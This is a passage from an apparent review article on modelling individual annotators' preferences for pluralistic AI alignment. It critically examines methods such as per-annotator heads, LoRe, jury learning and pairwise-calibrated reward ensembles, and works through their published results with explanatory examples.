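In these tests, the new user shared an objective with somebody in the training data. But anonymous P3L also averaged 94.3% on the robot arm and 78.0% on driving when it adapted, with 30 labels, to a kind of user left out of training. So it can adapt to a held-out user without annotators' identities, at least when the user has one clear goal and supplies dozens of labels.

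It is less clear that P3L learns these directions from the conflict between people. Reversing a label flips the sign of a difference, which does not change how much that difference contributes to the spread in any direction. The labels can affect the directions only through the average difference, which is small when preferences are evenly opposed. The anonymous version also trains its encoder without labels. Its directions therefore mostly reflect how the recordings differ, and only the new user's labels determine which of those differences matter to that person.

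Predicting a user's choices was also much easier than training a robot to do what the user wanted. Kalra and colleagues trained the simulated kitchen robot on each user's inferred rewards. With four possible tasks, anonymous P3L predicted 72% of choices correctly, but the robot completed the user's preferred task in only 5% of attempts. When the training data recorded who had made each choice, prediction accuracy rose only to 78%, but the robot succeeded in 66% of attempts.

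## How well do models of individual annotators predict those people?

P3L did better when its training data recorded who had made each choice. With such a record, a developer can model each annotator directly and test the model on that person's held-out labels. Predicting a new person's labels is harder, and designs differ in how much information they need from that person.

### One model or one head per annotator

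The most direct design is to train a separate model on each annotator's labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared this with a shared network that has one head per annotator, so that every label helps to train the network.

The data came from the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators marked as hate speech or not. Each post had about three labels, and the average annotator labelled about 4,800 posts. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the hate speech and raises few false alarms.

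| | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual annotators' labels | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 21 minutes |
| Separate model per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Shared network, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The shared network predicted individual annotators' labels better than the separate models did, and trained in a seventh of the time. Davani and colleagues think the separate models did worse because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

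The single model was not scored against individual annotators' labels, so the results don't show how much an annotator's own output head improves on it. Comparing the two F1 columns doesn't show this either, because the scores are for different tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues found that identification numbers helped predict the labels of known annotators, which is better evidence that personal models work.

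Heads need a lot of labels, especially when one answer is rare. Davani and colleagues also tried GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators had marked for emotions. Of these, 29 had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Only 1.6% of labels recorded fear, so 100 labels would typically include one or two examples. With all 82 annotators, the heads' majority vote beat the single model on two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, it beat the single model on four. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the predictions were again tested against the majority label.

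A network with a separate output head for each annotator has no head for someone who didn't label its training data. The developer could train one, but few users would supply the hundreds of labels needed. Davani and colleagues suggest that a network with many heads could adjust to different value systems without retraining, though they don't test this.

They also suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one head per group, since some datasets have thousands of annotators. A new person would then need to label only enough examples to identify the right group. But each head would still learn the average labeller of its group rather than any one person. Xu and Jurgens warn that when the groups are demographic, such models can lose the variation within each group.

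### Describing a person with a few numbers

Another option is to describe each annotator with a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A single network then predicts each person's label from the item and that person's embedding. Xu and Jurgens note that this scales to thousands of annotators with few labels each, which is difficult with a separate head for each annotator.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) use embeddings to model every labeller in a dataset, so that a developer can choose whose views count. The developer specifies a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for people over 60. The system repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen labellers who fit the description and predicts each juror's decision. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

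Suppose a dataset has 90 labellers under 60, who rate a joke about ageing 1 out of 4 for offensiveness, and ten over 60, who rate it 3. The uniform average is 1.2, while a jury with half its seats reserved for the older group averages 2. Whoever sets the jury's weights is deciding whose judgement should matter, whereas HyRe's weights are chosen to estimate what one person thinks.

Jurors come from the dataset, so a new person is represented only by labellers with similar characteristics. Those labellers are a weak substitute for the person's own labels, given that Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information barely helped predict the labels of new annotators.

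LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires less from a new user. Its reward model outputs B shared scores for each reply, and person i's reward is a weighted average of them:

r_i = w_i1 R_1 + w_i2 R_2 + … + w_iB R_B

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. During training, the developer fits the shared scores and everyone's weights together, using comparisons grouped by person. For a new user, the developer keeps the scores fixed and finds the weights that give the lowest log loss on that user's comparisons.

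Suppose each reply is scored on detail and brevity. Reply A beats reply B by 2 points on detail and loses by 1 point on brevity. For a user who gives each score a weight of 0.5, the reward gap is 0.5 in favour of A, so the user picks A 62% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.2 on detail and 0.8 on brevity, the gap is 0.4 in favour of B, and the user picks A 40% of the time.

This resembles reweighting the heads of an ensemble, and it also can't favour a reply that gets a lower value than the alternative on every score. But LoRe's scores should be more useful than randomly varied heads, because training fits them to the differences between people. This training requires the developer to know which labels came from the same person.

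| Design | What the developer stores for each known annotator | What a new person has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | A whole model | Enough labels to train a model |
| Shared network with heads | One head | Enough labels to train a head |
| Annotator embeddings | A list of numbers | Enough labels to fit the list |
| Jury learning | An embedding and personal characteristics | Characteristics, so that similar labellers can stand in |
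| LoRe | One weight per shared score | A few comparisons |

Bose and colleagues also describe two rival designs. PAL gives each person an ideal point, which is a mixture of a few prototypes, and scores replies by their distance from it. Variational preference learning trains a network that turns a person's comparisons into an embedding, so a new user needs no separate fitting step. Bose and colleagues argue that such methods need a lot of data from each user, though they were promoting an alternative.

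### LoRe in a changing population

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses LoRe in a pipeline for keeping AI systems up to date with changing values. The developer learns the shared scores once. When a user asks a question, the AI system generates several replies, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, new people answer a small set of comparisons. The developer fits weights for each person and adds the resulting reward models to the jury pool, without relearning the shared scores. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights.

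Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had a weight for each of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand, giving purity more weight in the 16th, for example. Weights could be negative, unlike in LoRe. The fitted reward models put pairs of replies in the same order as the simulated people's true preferences 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

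The lowest of these figures, 86% for the 20th-century jurors, is arguably the most impressive, because reaching it required learning about the individual. Those jurors' rankings had correlations below 0.1, which means two jurors would order only about 53% of pairs the same way. The 16th-century jurors ranked replies similarly, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the question. At that level, two jurors would agree on the order of roughly 80% of pairs, so a model could score well without learning much about the individual.

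But the test was easy in one respect, because Freedman gave the fitting procedure the same six moral dimensions that had generated the choices. The procedure only had to estimate six weights. With real annotators, a developer would first have to learn the shared scores, and some people's preferences might not fit them.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can drift from the population. Suppose the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values shift by at most δ between rounds. Then

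distance from jury to population ≤ average error in jurors' weights + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The last term is the error from keeping older jurors. With five rounds and a shift of 0.1 per round, it is 0.2. A longer window increases this error but reduces sampling error by making the jury larger.

The formula represents each person by the closest match that the fixed scores allow. If a person cares about something that none of the scores measure, the bound doesn't include the resulting error, so the jury could satisfy the bound and still misrepresent that person badly.

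Even an accurate model of a person may not influence the reply. When Freedman mixed jurors from all three centuries, the winner for two of the three questions depended on the voting rule.

### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) seems to show that modelling annotators individually makes predictions worse where people disagree. The study used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal.

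The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels, another learned from soft labels, and the third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts. They averaged the probabilities from the 106 heads to get a single prediction for each post. The last row of the table covers posts that every annotator called either hate speech or offensive, with at least one vote for each label.

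| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Average of 106 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the heads learned individual boundaries that don't generalise to contested posts, and that the solution has to be a change in how people annotate. They recommend using a graduated scale of harm and annotators from the communities that the posts target. Those may be good ideas, but the experiment doesn't show that the heads failed to predict their own annotators.

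Averaging the heads merges the individual predictions again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute this averaging to Davani and colleagues, but Davani and colleagues took a majority vote among the heads, which also merges the predictions.

The scoring also counts minority views as errors. If two annotators chose hate speech and one chose offensive, hate speech was the correct answer, so a head that perfectly copied the third annotator would be marked wrong. On posts where the annotators split two to one, perfect copies of all three would average only 67%.

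The average also covers 106 people, while the label counted as correct comes from only three. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. If three of them label it and split two to one, the majority will choose hate speech only 60% of the time. A perfect model of the whole population would score 60% on such posts, which is not far above what these models achieved. Low accuracy on disputed posts partly reflects which three people happened to label each one.

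The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each model agreed with individual annotators. On disputed posts, the majority-label model matched the minority's answer 29.1% of the time, and the average of the heads did so 30.7% of the time. If every disputed post split two to one, the chance that a model matches a randomly chosen one of the three annotators is

⅔ × (share matching the majority) + ⅓ × (share matching the minority)

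This gives 48.3% for the majority-label model and 46.6% for the average of the heads. Both models score about 64% when posts the annotators agreed on are included. Averaging the heads therefore predicted individual people's labels about as well as training on majority labels did. It still did badly on offensive posts, perhaps because heads with as few as 50 training posts had not learned that category well.

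The drop in confidence is also hard to interpret. Averaging heads that disagree automatically lowers confidence, and a model that was 50% confident about everything would also have had low confidence when it was wrong. Showing that confidence had become more accurate would require comparing it with how often the model was right.

HateXplain seems promising for modelling individuals. Its annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had more than half of their combined highlighted words in common. Pairs who agreed on the label had similar overlap. This suggests that many annotators noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful, which is the kind of stable difference a head could learn. Scoring each head on its own annotator's unseen labels would show whether it had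 learned this difference.

### Scoring predictions person by person

The Learning With Disagreements competitions have moved towards that kind of test. The 2023 edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language, but didn't score predictions for individual annotators. In the 2025 edition, one task was to predict the distribution of labels and another was to predict each named annotator's answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that 15 teams took part and 11 of them attempted the second task.

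One item asks how close in meaning the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, on a scale from −5 to 5. The four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The competition measured the average distance between predicted and actual answers as a share of the scale. To get an average error below 3.25 points on this item, or 32.5% of the scale, a model has to predict different answers for different annotators. Predicting the same answer for all four gives an error of exactly 3.25 points if that answer is between −1 and 4, and a larger error otherwise.

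The four datasets varied greatly in how much they revealed about each person:

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 500 |
| VariErr NLI (inference) | 4 | about 480 |
| MultiPICo (irony) | 506 | about 190 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 872 | about 37 |

Several teams gave a large language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels and asked it to predict that person's answer to a new item. One team, DeMeVa, used ten examples per person and found that how it selected them mattered. Another, Opt-ICL, trained its model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then included as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Prompting with examples could suit new users, who would only need to label some examples. But the competitors generally had earlier labels from the people they were predicting, and had often trained on those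 labels.

A third team, McMaster, gave its model demographic facts and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. That seems to conflict with Orlikowski and colleagues' results for new annotators. This may be because the facts helped the model recognise annotators already in its training data. When a dataset has only four annotators, age, gender and nationality may identify each of them, so the model could learn how each person labels without learning anything about their nationalities.

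Another team found that averaging several predictions from a language model, or taking a vote among them, reliably improved its results. If every prediction is for the same person, averaging reduces random errors without erasing that person's views.

### Who is easier to predict?

The broadest evidence on known annotators comes from *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 methods on 46 English-language datasets. The methods include per-annotator heads, techniques from recommender systems and simple averages. The researchers held out about 5% of the labels in each dataset and measured how well each method predicted them.

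For each annotator, they calculated a disagreement score, which is the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different rating. They also calculated sparsity, the share of texts that the annotator hadn't rated. They then fitted a statistical model:

error = usual error for that method and dataset + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × sparsity + adjustment for the number of test labels

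Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average annotator. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range.

People who agreed more with others were easier to predict. Each standard deviation of disagreement was associated with an increase of 0.025 in prediction error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a yes/no question with yes/no predictions, that means 2.5 more errors per 100 labels. On a scale from 0 to 4, it would raise a typical error of about 1.3 points to 1.4. The effect is modest for most people but larger for outliers. Someone whose disagreement is three standard deviations above the average would have 7.5 more errors per 100 yes/no labels. The result held when the researchers left out each family of methods in turn and when they resampled the datasets.

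Lowmanstone and colleagues take this as evidence that current methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. They may be right, but disagreement can also come from carelessness. Two annotators might each depart from the usual answer on 30% of yes/no items, one by applying a consistent but unusual standard and the other by clicking the wrong button at random. A good personal model could predict the first annotator's answers almost perfectly, but no model could predict the second's more than 70% of the time. Both would get the same disagreement score, so careless annotators could produce some of the association even if the methods were unbiased. Repeated labels from the same annotators would help to separate the two explanations.

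Sparsity, the share of texts a person left unrated, made no significant difference. The confidence interval for its effect runs from −0.001 to 0.003, so a large, steady benefit from extra labels is unlikely. But the analysis could have missed a benefit that comes mostly from the first few labels, because in a dataset of 10,000 texts, going from 5 labels to 50 reduces sparsity by less than half a percentage point. People who label a lot may also differ from people who label a little, for instance in how careful they are.

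Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold ratings for privacy won't get much worse predictions, though they note that their study is correlational. The study can't support this suggestion for people who withhold all their ratings, because every annotator in it had at least one training label.

On some datasets, the most accurate way to predict individual annotators' ratings was to assume that everyone would give a text its average rating. Personal models have to estimate how someone differs from the average, and when labels are noisy or scarce, that estimate can make the predictions worse.

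### A new person with unusual views

Most of these tests use annotators whose labels were in the training data, and Freedman's pipeline adapted to simulated people. None of the tests measures how well a method predicts a new, real person with unusual views, but their designs give some idea of when such prediction could work.

A person can be unusual because they combine common tastes in a rare way. For example, many annotators may like detailed replies and many may like informal ones, but hardly any may like both. LoRe can represent a new user who likes both by giving weight to both scores, and a few comparisons may be enough to find the weights. A design that picks one existing head or group would fit this user poorly, because no single annotator or group matches.

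Predicting a person is harder if they care about something that few training annotators cared about. LoRe's training minimises the average loss over people, and the number of scores is limited. Suppose there is room for one more score. A score that captures a taste shared by 5% of people might reduce their loss by 0.2, which lowers the average by 0.01. A score that reduces the loss of 60% of people by only 0.05 lowers the average by 0.03, so training would add that one instead. The rarer taste would then have no score of its own, and a new user's labels could not add one while the scores stay fixed, however many labels they gave.

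Even when a model can represent someone's views, a few labels may not reveal them. Suppose a person disagrees with the usual answer on 20% of items. If the developer asks about five random items, there is a 33% chance that the person gives the usual answer to all of them and looks typical. With 20 items, the chance is about 1%.

A developer can improve these odds by asking about items on which people are known to differ, which is why Freedman chose questions on topics such as religion and marriage. But this approach depends on earlier annotators having disagreed. If they all gave the same answer to an item, the developer has no reason to ask a new person about it, even though that person may disagree with all of them.

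## Can an ensemble represent disagreement without averaging it away?

Most methods for modelling individual annotators need a record of who gave each label, but many preference datasets include only the votes on each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses those votes to train an ensemble of reward models so that, for each pair, the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it.

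### Pairwise calibration

Each member of the ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble's vote for reply A over reply B is

p̂ = sum of the weights of the members that score A above B

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if p̂ equals p for every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of replies.

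Suppose 70% of annotators prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B. A single model that gives all its probability to one reply has a squared error of 0.09 if it picks A and 0.49 if it picks B. If one such model picks A and another picks B, averaging them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 matches the annotators' split, so the error is zero.

Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with three annotators. Two rank three replies A-B-C, and the third ranks them B-A-C. Two reward models with these rankings, weighted ⅔ and ⅓, reproduce the votes on every pair. An ensemble can also reproduce the circular votes that no single score could fit, using one equally weighted model for each of the three rankings behind them.

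The formula counts which reply each member prefers but not by how much. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70% for A, but it does so by giving A a higher score, so a chatbot trained to maximise that score will favour A for everyone. With a calibrated ensemble, a developer can train a separate chatbot on each member's rewards, and 30% of the weight will belong to chatbots that favour B. In practice, developers usually also penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, so a chatbot that favours B may still produce A some of the time.

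### How many members are enough?

An ensemble containing every annotator's own reward function would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can observe those functions, and the ensemble would be as large as the population. A much smaller ensemble can provably come close to perfect calibration.

Their proof works like an opinion poll. It draws k annotators at random and gives each one's reward function equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do no worse than the average, so some ensemble of k members has an error of 1/(4k) or less. To reach an error of ε, at most 1/(4ε) members are needed, rounded up. However many annotators and prompts there are, 25 members are enough for an error of 0.01, which is a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for a typical miss of 5 points.

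The proof assumes that each annotator's choices follow a fixed set of scores, so it doesn't cover people who hesitate. It also shows only that a good small ensemble exists, and finding one is harder. Even with a single prompt, a finite list of replies and exact vote shares, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

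A calibrated ensemble for m replies never needs more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 46 for ten replies. The difficulty is that only some combinations of vote shares can come from consistent rankings. Any ranking of three replies agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three shares must add up to between 100% and 200%, and they cannot all be 70%. The number of conditions grows quickly as replies are added, and an algorithm that found calibrated ensembles could also be used to check all of them. It could then solve the problem of ordering items to break the fewest of a list of demands such as "X before Y", which is known to be hard. This result concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so a method could still get close on real data.

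### Removing extreme members

A calibrated ensemble might contain members with views that almost everyone rejects. To identify them, the researchers define a disagreement score, which is the chance that a member and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different replies in a random pair. A member is an outlier if

disagreement score > β × lowest achievable score + (β + 1)√ε

where ε is the ensemble's calibration error and β is a number of at least 2 that the developer chooses. Outliers can hold no more than 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. The developer can remove them all and still have a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². This takes no extra labels, because the members to remove are those that differ most from the ensemble's own votes.

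Suppose people mostly agree, so that the best single model disagrees with them 5% of the time. If ε is 0.0001 and β is 6, an outlier is a member that disagrees with people more than 37% of the time. Outliers have at most 20% of the ensemble's weight, and removing them raises the error to no more than 0.044, which is a typical miss of 21 points.

The theorem is much less useful when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority's reply, so even the best single model would disagree with people about 37% of the time. At that rate, with a calibration error of 0.01, the threshold for an outlier is above 100% for every permitted β, so no member can qualify.

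Removing outliers can also hurt people with unusual views. A member that disagrees with most annotators may be the only good match for someone who does too. The theorem limits how much removing outliers can distort the vote shares, but not how much it can worsen the best match for any particular person.

### Training the members one at a time

The researchers build their ensembles step by step. The first reward model trains on the vote shares, with squared error as the loss. They then calculate what the ensemble still gets wrong on each pair:

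residual = p − p̂

The researchers train the next model to bring its Bradley–Terry probability for each pair as close as possible to the residual. They then add it to the ensemble, recalculate all the weights to minimise the training error, and repeat. They can stop at a fixed number of members or when the validation error stops falling.

Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer A and that the first model picks A. The ensemble's vote for A is 100%, so the residual is −0.3. The next model can't output a negative probability. The closest it can get is 0%, so it learns to pick B. The researchers can then reduce the error to zero by setting the weights to 0.7 and 0.3.

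As written, however, the formula depends on which reply comes first. If the same pair is listed as B against A, the vote share is 30%, the ensemble's vote is 0% and the residual is +0.3. The next model is then trained to give B a probability of 30%, so it picks A, just like the first model. A developer could avoid this by always listing the majority's choice first. The procedure is still a heuristic, and none of the theorems guarantees that it will find a well-calibrated ensemble.

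### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Besides MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they used Reddit TL;DR, which contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from ten existing reward models.

The best possible single decisive model picks the majority's reply every time. On prompts left out of training, ensembles of only two to four members had a lower calibration error than this model on all four datasets. The improvement levelled off at around six members.

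That comparison is easier to win than it looks. Take any reward model and its exact opposite, and give each half the weight. This pair predicts 50% every time and has learned nothing from the votes. If m is the share of annotators who chose the majority's reply, the pair's squared error is (m − ½)² and the best single model's is (1 − m)². The difference is

(m − ½)² − (1 − m)² = m − ¾

The uninformative pair therefore does better whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The last column of the table below applies this formula to the published averages for each dataset.

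| Dataset | Preference pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of the uninformative pair minus error of the best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | +0.09 |

On MultiPref, an ensemble could beat the best single model by a wide margin without learning anything. The Reddit result is better evidence, because an ensemble had to learn something about the votes to win there. A more demanding test would compare the ensemble with the probabilities from one Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels, which can also predict a probability such as 70%.

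The small number of votes per pair also inflates every measured error. If the true share is 70% and four people vote, the observed share has an expected squared error of 0.21/4, or about 0.05, so even a perfect ensemble would have that much measured error on average. The researchers prove that this adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't bias comparisons between ensembles. They also prove that, with enough labelled pairs, an ensemble's error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new pairs, apart from this constant.

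### Do the members have distinct preferences?

To see how much the members differed, the researchers generated 100 replies to each of 50 new prompts and had every member rank each set. They measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between two members was 0.15 on MultiPref, 0.20 on HelpSteer2, 0.26 on PersonalLLM and 0.40 on Reddit TL;DR. This means that two members put a pair of replies in the same order between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the dataset.

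The ensemble's members were clearly not copies of one another, but they may not have differed in the ways people do. Banerjee and colleagues found that reward models can disagree considerably even after identical training. Training several models on the same vote shares with different random seeds would show how much of the variety came from chance, but the researchers don't report such a comparison.

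Their examples suggest fairly mild differences. On a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all chose cautious, neutral replies that differed mainly in length and emphasis. On a question about the most difficult sport, one member chose a reply that included chess, while the first and fifth chose the same reply about skating, skiing and base jumping. The researchers picked these prompts by hand. They also had each member choose among existing replies instead of training a chatbot on its rewards, so they did not test how eight separately trained chatbots would behave.

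### Why calibration doesn't guarantee a match with a person

Suppose people split evenly on two preference pairs. One compares a short reply with a long one, and the other compares a formal reply with an informal one. The same votes could come from either of these populations:

| | Half the people prefer | The other half prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population 1 | Short and formal | Long and informal |
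| Population 2 | Short and informal | Long and formal |

An ensemble with one member for each half of population 1 is perfectly calibrated for both populations. Everyone in population 1 has a member that agrees with them on both pairs, but each member agrees with each person in population 2 on only one pair.

The problem gets worse with more questions. Suppose people split evenly on each of 20 pairs. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward model and its opposite then has zero calibration error, but if each person's 20 choices are independent of one another, the better of the two members will agree with a typical person on only about 59% of the pairs.

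Collecting more votes on each pair would not distinguish the two populations, because their vote shares are identical. The developer needs to know how many people give each combination of answers. Half of population 1 prefers short and formal replies, and nobody in population 2 does. A record of who gave each label would reveal this difference if the same people labelled both pairs.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that infinitely many populations can produce the same votes, and it aims only to find some calibrated ensemble, not to recover the real groups. The structure of reward models may help in practice, because a member that scores short replies higher on one prompt will probably do so on similar prompts, and people's tastes probably carry over in the same way. But this doesn't show whether the people who like short replies also like formal ones.

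### Tuning diversity instead of matching it

Pairwise calibration requires the members' votes to match the annotators', which determines how much the members should disagree. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) treats the amount of disagreement as something to tune. Its method, EDO, extends weak ensemble learning (WEL), which Huang, Abeynayake and Cui introduced in *Weak Ensemble Learning from Multiple Annotators for Subjective Text Classification* (2025).

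Both methods can train every member on the pooled labels, picking a random annotator's label for each item, or train each member on one annotator's labels. EDO then freezes the members and learns only how many to use and how much weight to give each.

The loss rewards accuracy and a close match to the soft labels, and it penalises large weights. It also includes a diversity term, which for each item is

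D = sum over all members k and l of w_k × w_l × |f_k − f_l|

where w is a member's weight and |f_k − f_l| is the difference between two members' predictions, added up over the possible labels. Suppose two members have equal weights, and one predicts 90% yes while the other predicts 30%. They differ by 0.6 on "yes" and by 0.6 on "no", so D is 2 × ½ × ½ × 1.2 = 0.6. If both predict 60%, D is zero.

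EDO adds the diversity term to the loss with either a minus sign, which preserves disagreement, or a plus sign, which suppresses it. Cui and colleagues intend the minus sign for genuine differences of interpretation and the plus sign for disagreement caused by problems such as very rare labels. But they acknowledge that EDO can't distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, and the developer chooses the sign by trying both on a validation set. Because the members are frozen, the diversity term can only shift weight towards or away from members that disagree with the rest.

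EDO's final output is still a weighted average, and its target is the distribution of labels for each item, not one annotator's answers. It therefore uses disagreement among its members to better estimate the average labeller.

Cui and colleagues tested EDO on four yes/no tasks from the 2023 Learning With Disagreements competition. The tasks were to detect misogyny in Arabic posts (ArMIS), abuse in conversations with chatbots (ConvAbuse), hate speech in posts about Brexit (HS-Brexit) and offensive posts on several topics (MD-Agreement). The table gives the log loss against the soft labels, and lower is better.

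| | ArMIS | ConvAbuse | HS-Brexit | MD-Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, log loss on soft labels | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Single model, absolute distance from soft labels | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Vote among five models | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| WEL | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| EDO, random annotator for each item | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| EDO, one annotator per member | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

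EDO with random annotators had the lowest log loss on every dataset, up to 78% below the single model in the first row. But that model is a very weak baseline. On all four datasets, it did worse than predicting 50% for everything, which gives a log loss of 0.69. Its published average absolute distance from the soft labels on ConvAbuse is 4.81, which is impossible because the maximum for a yes/no task is 2.

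WEL is a stronger baseline, and whether EDO beats it depends on the measure. EDO with random annotators had a lower squared error on all four datasets, but WEL had a smaller absolute distance from the soft labels and a higher F1 score on all four. On ConvAbuse, EDO's log loss was less than half of WEL's, although their squared errors were close (0.064 for EDO and 0.070 for WEL). This suggests that WEL made a few extremely overconfident predictions, which log loss penalizes heavily.

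In one ConvAbuse example, a user asked whether a chatbot was just giving random responses, got a paragraph about carbon offsets, and answered "seems so". One annotator in five found this abusive. EDO with random annotators gave a 35% probability of abuse, while WEL gave 88%.

It isn't clear that the diversity term is responsible for EDO's improvement. In an ablation using the accuracy and soft-label objectives together, adding the term with a minus sign reduced log loss by an average of 0.10. But log loss fell from 0.77 to 0.35 on HS-Brexit, which has only 168 test posts, and rose by an average of 0.01 on the other three datasets. With a plus sign, the term made log loss slightly worse on three of the four datasets.

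The version that trains each member on one annotator's labels comes closest to representing people, but Cui and colleagues didn't score each member on its own annotator's labels. This version had a higher log loss than the random version on every dataset. MD-Agreement has 670 annotators but only five labels per post, so individual annotators often gave too few labels to train a useful member.

### Using an ensemble without averaging it

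A developer who keeps the members separate still has to decide what a user sees. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes three options, based on the forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer reply A, the other 30 prefer reply B, and an ensemble has one member for each view. The table shows how many users would get the reply they prefer.

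| | Users who prefer A | Users who prefer B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give A | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Sample a member by weight | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58 |
| Choose the right member for each user | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100 |
| Show both replies | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100 |

Sampling a member in proportion to its weight preserves the population's split over many requests. People in the minority sometimes get the answer they want, but fewer people overall do, because the system chooses a member without knowing who is asking. The researchers think this method is most useful for creative work, such as writing stories or generating images, where a chatbot that always produces the same few replies would be dull.

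Sampling can also misrepresent what people like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies B-A-C and the other half ranks them C-A-B. The votes on every pair are evenly split, so an ensemble whose two members rank them A-B-C and C-B-A is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But sampling from that ensemble produces A half the time, although A is nobody's first choice. Calibrating first choices as well would require annotators to rank several replies or pick the best one.

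Choosing one member for each user avoids these problems if the ensemble contains a good match and the developer can find it. The researchers suggest choosing the member whose description best fits a preference the user has stated. But their training method produces members without descriptions, so someone would first have to work out which preferences each one reflects. The developer could instead use a few of the user's own labels to choose a member, as Lee and colleagues do.

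Showing several replies requires no information about the user. Shapira, Xiong and Singh suggest doing this when preferences are legitimately contested, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. But it takes more computing and more of the user's time, and some of the replies may be nearly identical. A system could instead merge them into a consensus statement, but that would again give everyone the same answer.

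The researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of the three options on highly contested or sensitive questions. Sampling is particularly risky when a member would do something harmful. If a member with 2% of the weight would help with a dangerous request that all the others refuse, a user who makes the request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

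## When is the average labeller the right target?

Developers can avoid averaging away disagreement between labellers, but whether they should depends on whether everyone needs the same answer. A platform has to either keep or remove a post, so one view has to prevail, but two people who ask which necklace to buy can get different replies.

### The case for averaging

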